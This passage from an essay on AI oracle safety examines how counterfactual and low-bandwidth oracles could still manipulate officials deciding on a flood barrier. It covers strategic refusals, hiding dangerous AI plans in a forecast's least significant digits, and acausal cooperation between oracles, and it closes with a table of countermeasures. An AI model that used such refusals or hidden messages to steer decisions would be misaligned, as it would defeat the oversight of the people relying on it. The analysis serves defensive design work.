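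Finally, oracles might cooperate without communicating if each expects the other to reason in the same way. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong concedes that this could defeat his designs. Two counterfactual oracles could each hide the plans for a dangerous AI in the least significant digits of a forecast, and that AI would then give the other oracle the maximum reward. Whether this would happen depends on how the oracles reason and what precautions people take. Cooperating through silence would be simpler, because two misaligned oracles that wanted the barrier built would only have to refuse the same question.

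### Allowing only short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the oracle to a list of answers that officials write and believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no". Officials read the answer it chooses, act on it, and reward the oracle once they can judge the result. Each question has to be a separate episode, so that the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together.

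Both arrows in the causal diagram remain, so the oracle still has a motive to influence the world and some means to do so. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. Their list of answers includes a blank one, which represents saying nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

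A refusal option weakens this design. An oracle that can answer "yes", "no" or "refuse" can convey up to 1.58 bits per question instead of 1. More importantly, if officials can verify its answers, whether to refuse may be the only choice it has left. If they ask whether the barrier will cost more than 6 billion euros, an oracle that wants it built can refuse, just as it could refuse to give the full figure.

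Short answers give an oracle fewer excuses to refuse, because a single "yes" can't contain a blueprint. If short answers reduced the share of hazardous answers from 1% to 0.1%, a misaligned oracle facing wary officials could withhold about 3% of harmless answers instead of 9%. But people can combine short answers. Ten yes-or-no questions can identify the weakest of 1,024 points on the barrier, so officials have to judge the danger of the whole series.

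Splitting a question between two oracles creates the same risk. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, officials trust messages of up to 5 bits and ask each oracle for half of a 10-bit answer. The two halves could form a dangerous message that neither oracle could send alone. The procedure is safe only if officials can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

### Deciding in advance what follows a refusal

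Officials can also commit to one default response to any refusal. Bengio and colleagues note that a withheld prediction can trigger a safe fallback policy. But a policy that is safe against an oracle that favours the barrier can let an oracle that opposes the barrier block it by refusing to answer.

The simplest version is to treat every refused project as having a fixed value, d, between 0 and 1. Suppose all true values are equally likely and ignore real hazards for the moment. An oracle that favours the project refuses whenever the true value is below d, and one that opposes it refuses whenever the value is above d. If p is the probability that the oracle favours the project, the average error in officials' estimates is

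p × d²/2 + (1 − p) × (1 − d)²/2

which is smallest when d = 1 − p. Officials who are 90% sure that the oracle favours the project should set d at 0.1, for an average error of 0.045. If they have no idea which way it leans, they should set d at 0.5, and the average error is 0.125. Assuming the worst by setting d at 0 would double this to 0.25. It would give an oracle that favours the project no reason to refuse, but one that opposes it could make any good project look worthless.

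If officials treat a refusal as bad news for the option under study, an oracle that favours the barrier can also exploit that rule by refusing a question about the salt marsh. Officials could instead ignore any criterion on which the oracle refuses to assess one of the options. But if it then refused to give the marsh's cost, officials would stop comparing costs, which would benefit the expensive barrier. It is safer to replace the oracle's figures with independent estimates for every option, though these may be less accurate.

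Postponing the decision instead lets an oracle that opposes the barrier block it by refusing to answer. If the estuary has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cause 10 billion euros of damage, leaving it unprotected for another year also costs 100 million euros on average. Officials could set a deadline and pay for an independent study. But if the study isn't ready by the deadline, an oracle that favours the barrier can keep refusing until then, and ministers will vote without the cost figure.

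Making the default after a refusal safer, such as by postponing the vote, can also cause more refusals, because the guardrail compares the danger of answering with the danger of not answering. Suppose the chance of a banking collapse is 0.10% whether officials release the cost figure or ministers vote without it. The guardrail then releases the figure. If postponing the vote would lower the chance after a refusal to 0.083%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of a collapse by more than a threshold of 0.1, and the guardrail would withhold it even with an honest predictor.

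Keeping the default secret would help little, because a good forecaster can predict what officials will do. If officials tossed a coin after each refusal to decide whether to build or cancel, an oracle that wanted either outcome would still have a reason to refuse whenever the true answer would count against that outcome.

The table compares the measures when officials use each one alone.

| Measure | Influence it prevents | Real hazards it lets through | What officials must trust |
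|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on refusals | Frequent strategic refusals, but not a single decisive one | Any that arise after the oracle has used up its refusals | Their estimate of how common real hazards are |
| Independent judge | Most refusals based on invented hazards | Those that only the oracle can foresee | The judge's forecasts and its independence from the oracle |
| Several oracles, with release if any answers | Strategic refusals by one oracle | Those that any one oracle misses | That the oracles don't share preferences |
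| Counterfactual oracle | Steering by an oracle that cares only about reward | All of them, unless a separate guardrail withholds answers | The automated scorer, and that training created no other preferences |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Steering through long answers, but not through refusals | Short answers that do harm alone or in combination | The list of safe answers, and that the oracle cares only about the current question |
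| Postponing the decision | Refusals meant to get a project approved | None through release, but delay can do harm | That the oracle doesn't benefit from delay |
| Treating silence as bad news | Refusals that hide an option's drawbacks | None through release, but officials may reject good options | Their judgement of which option the oracle favours |
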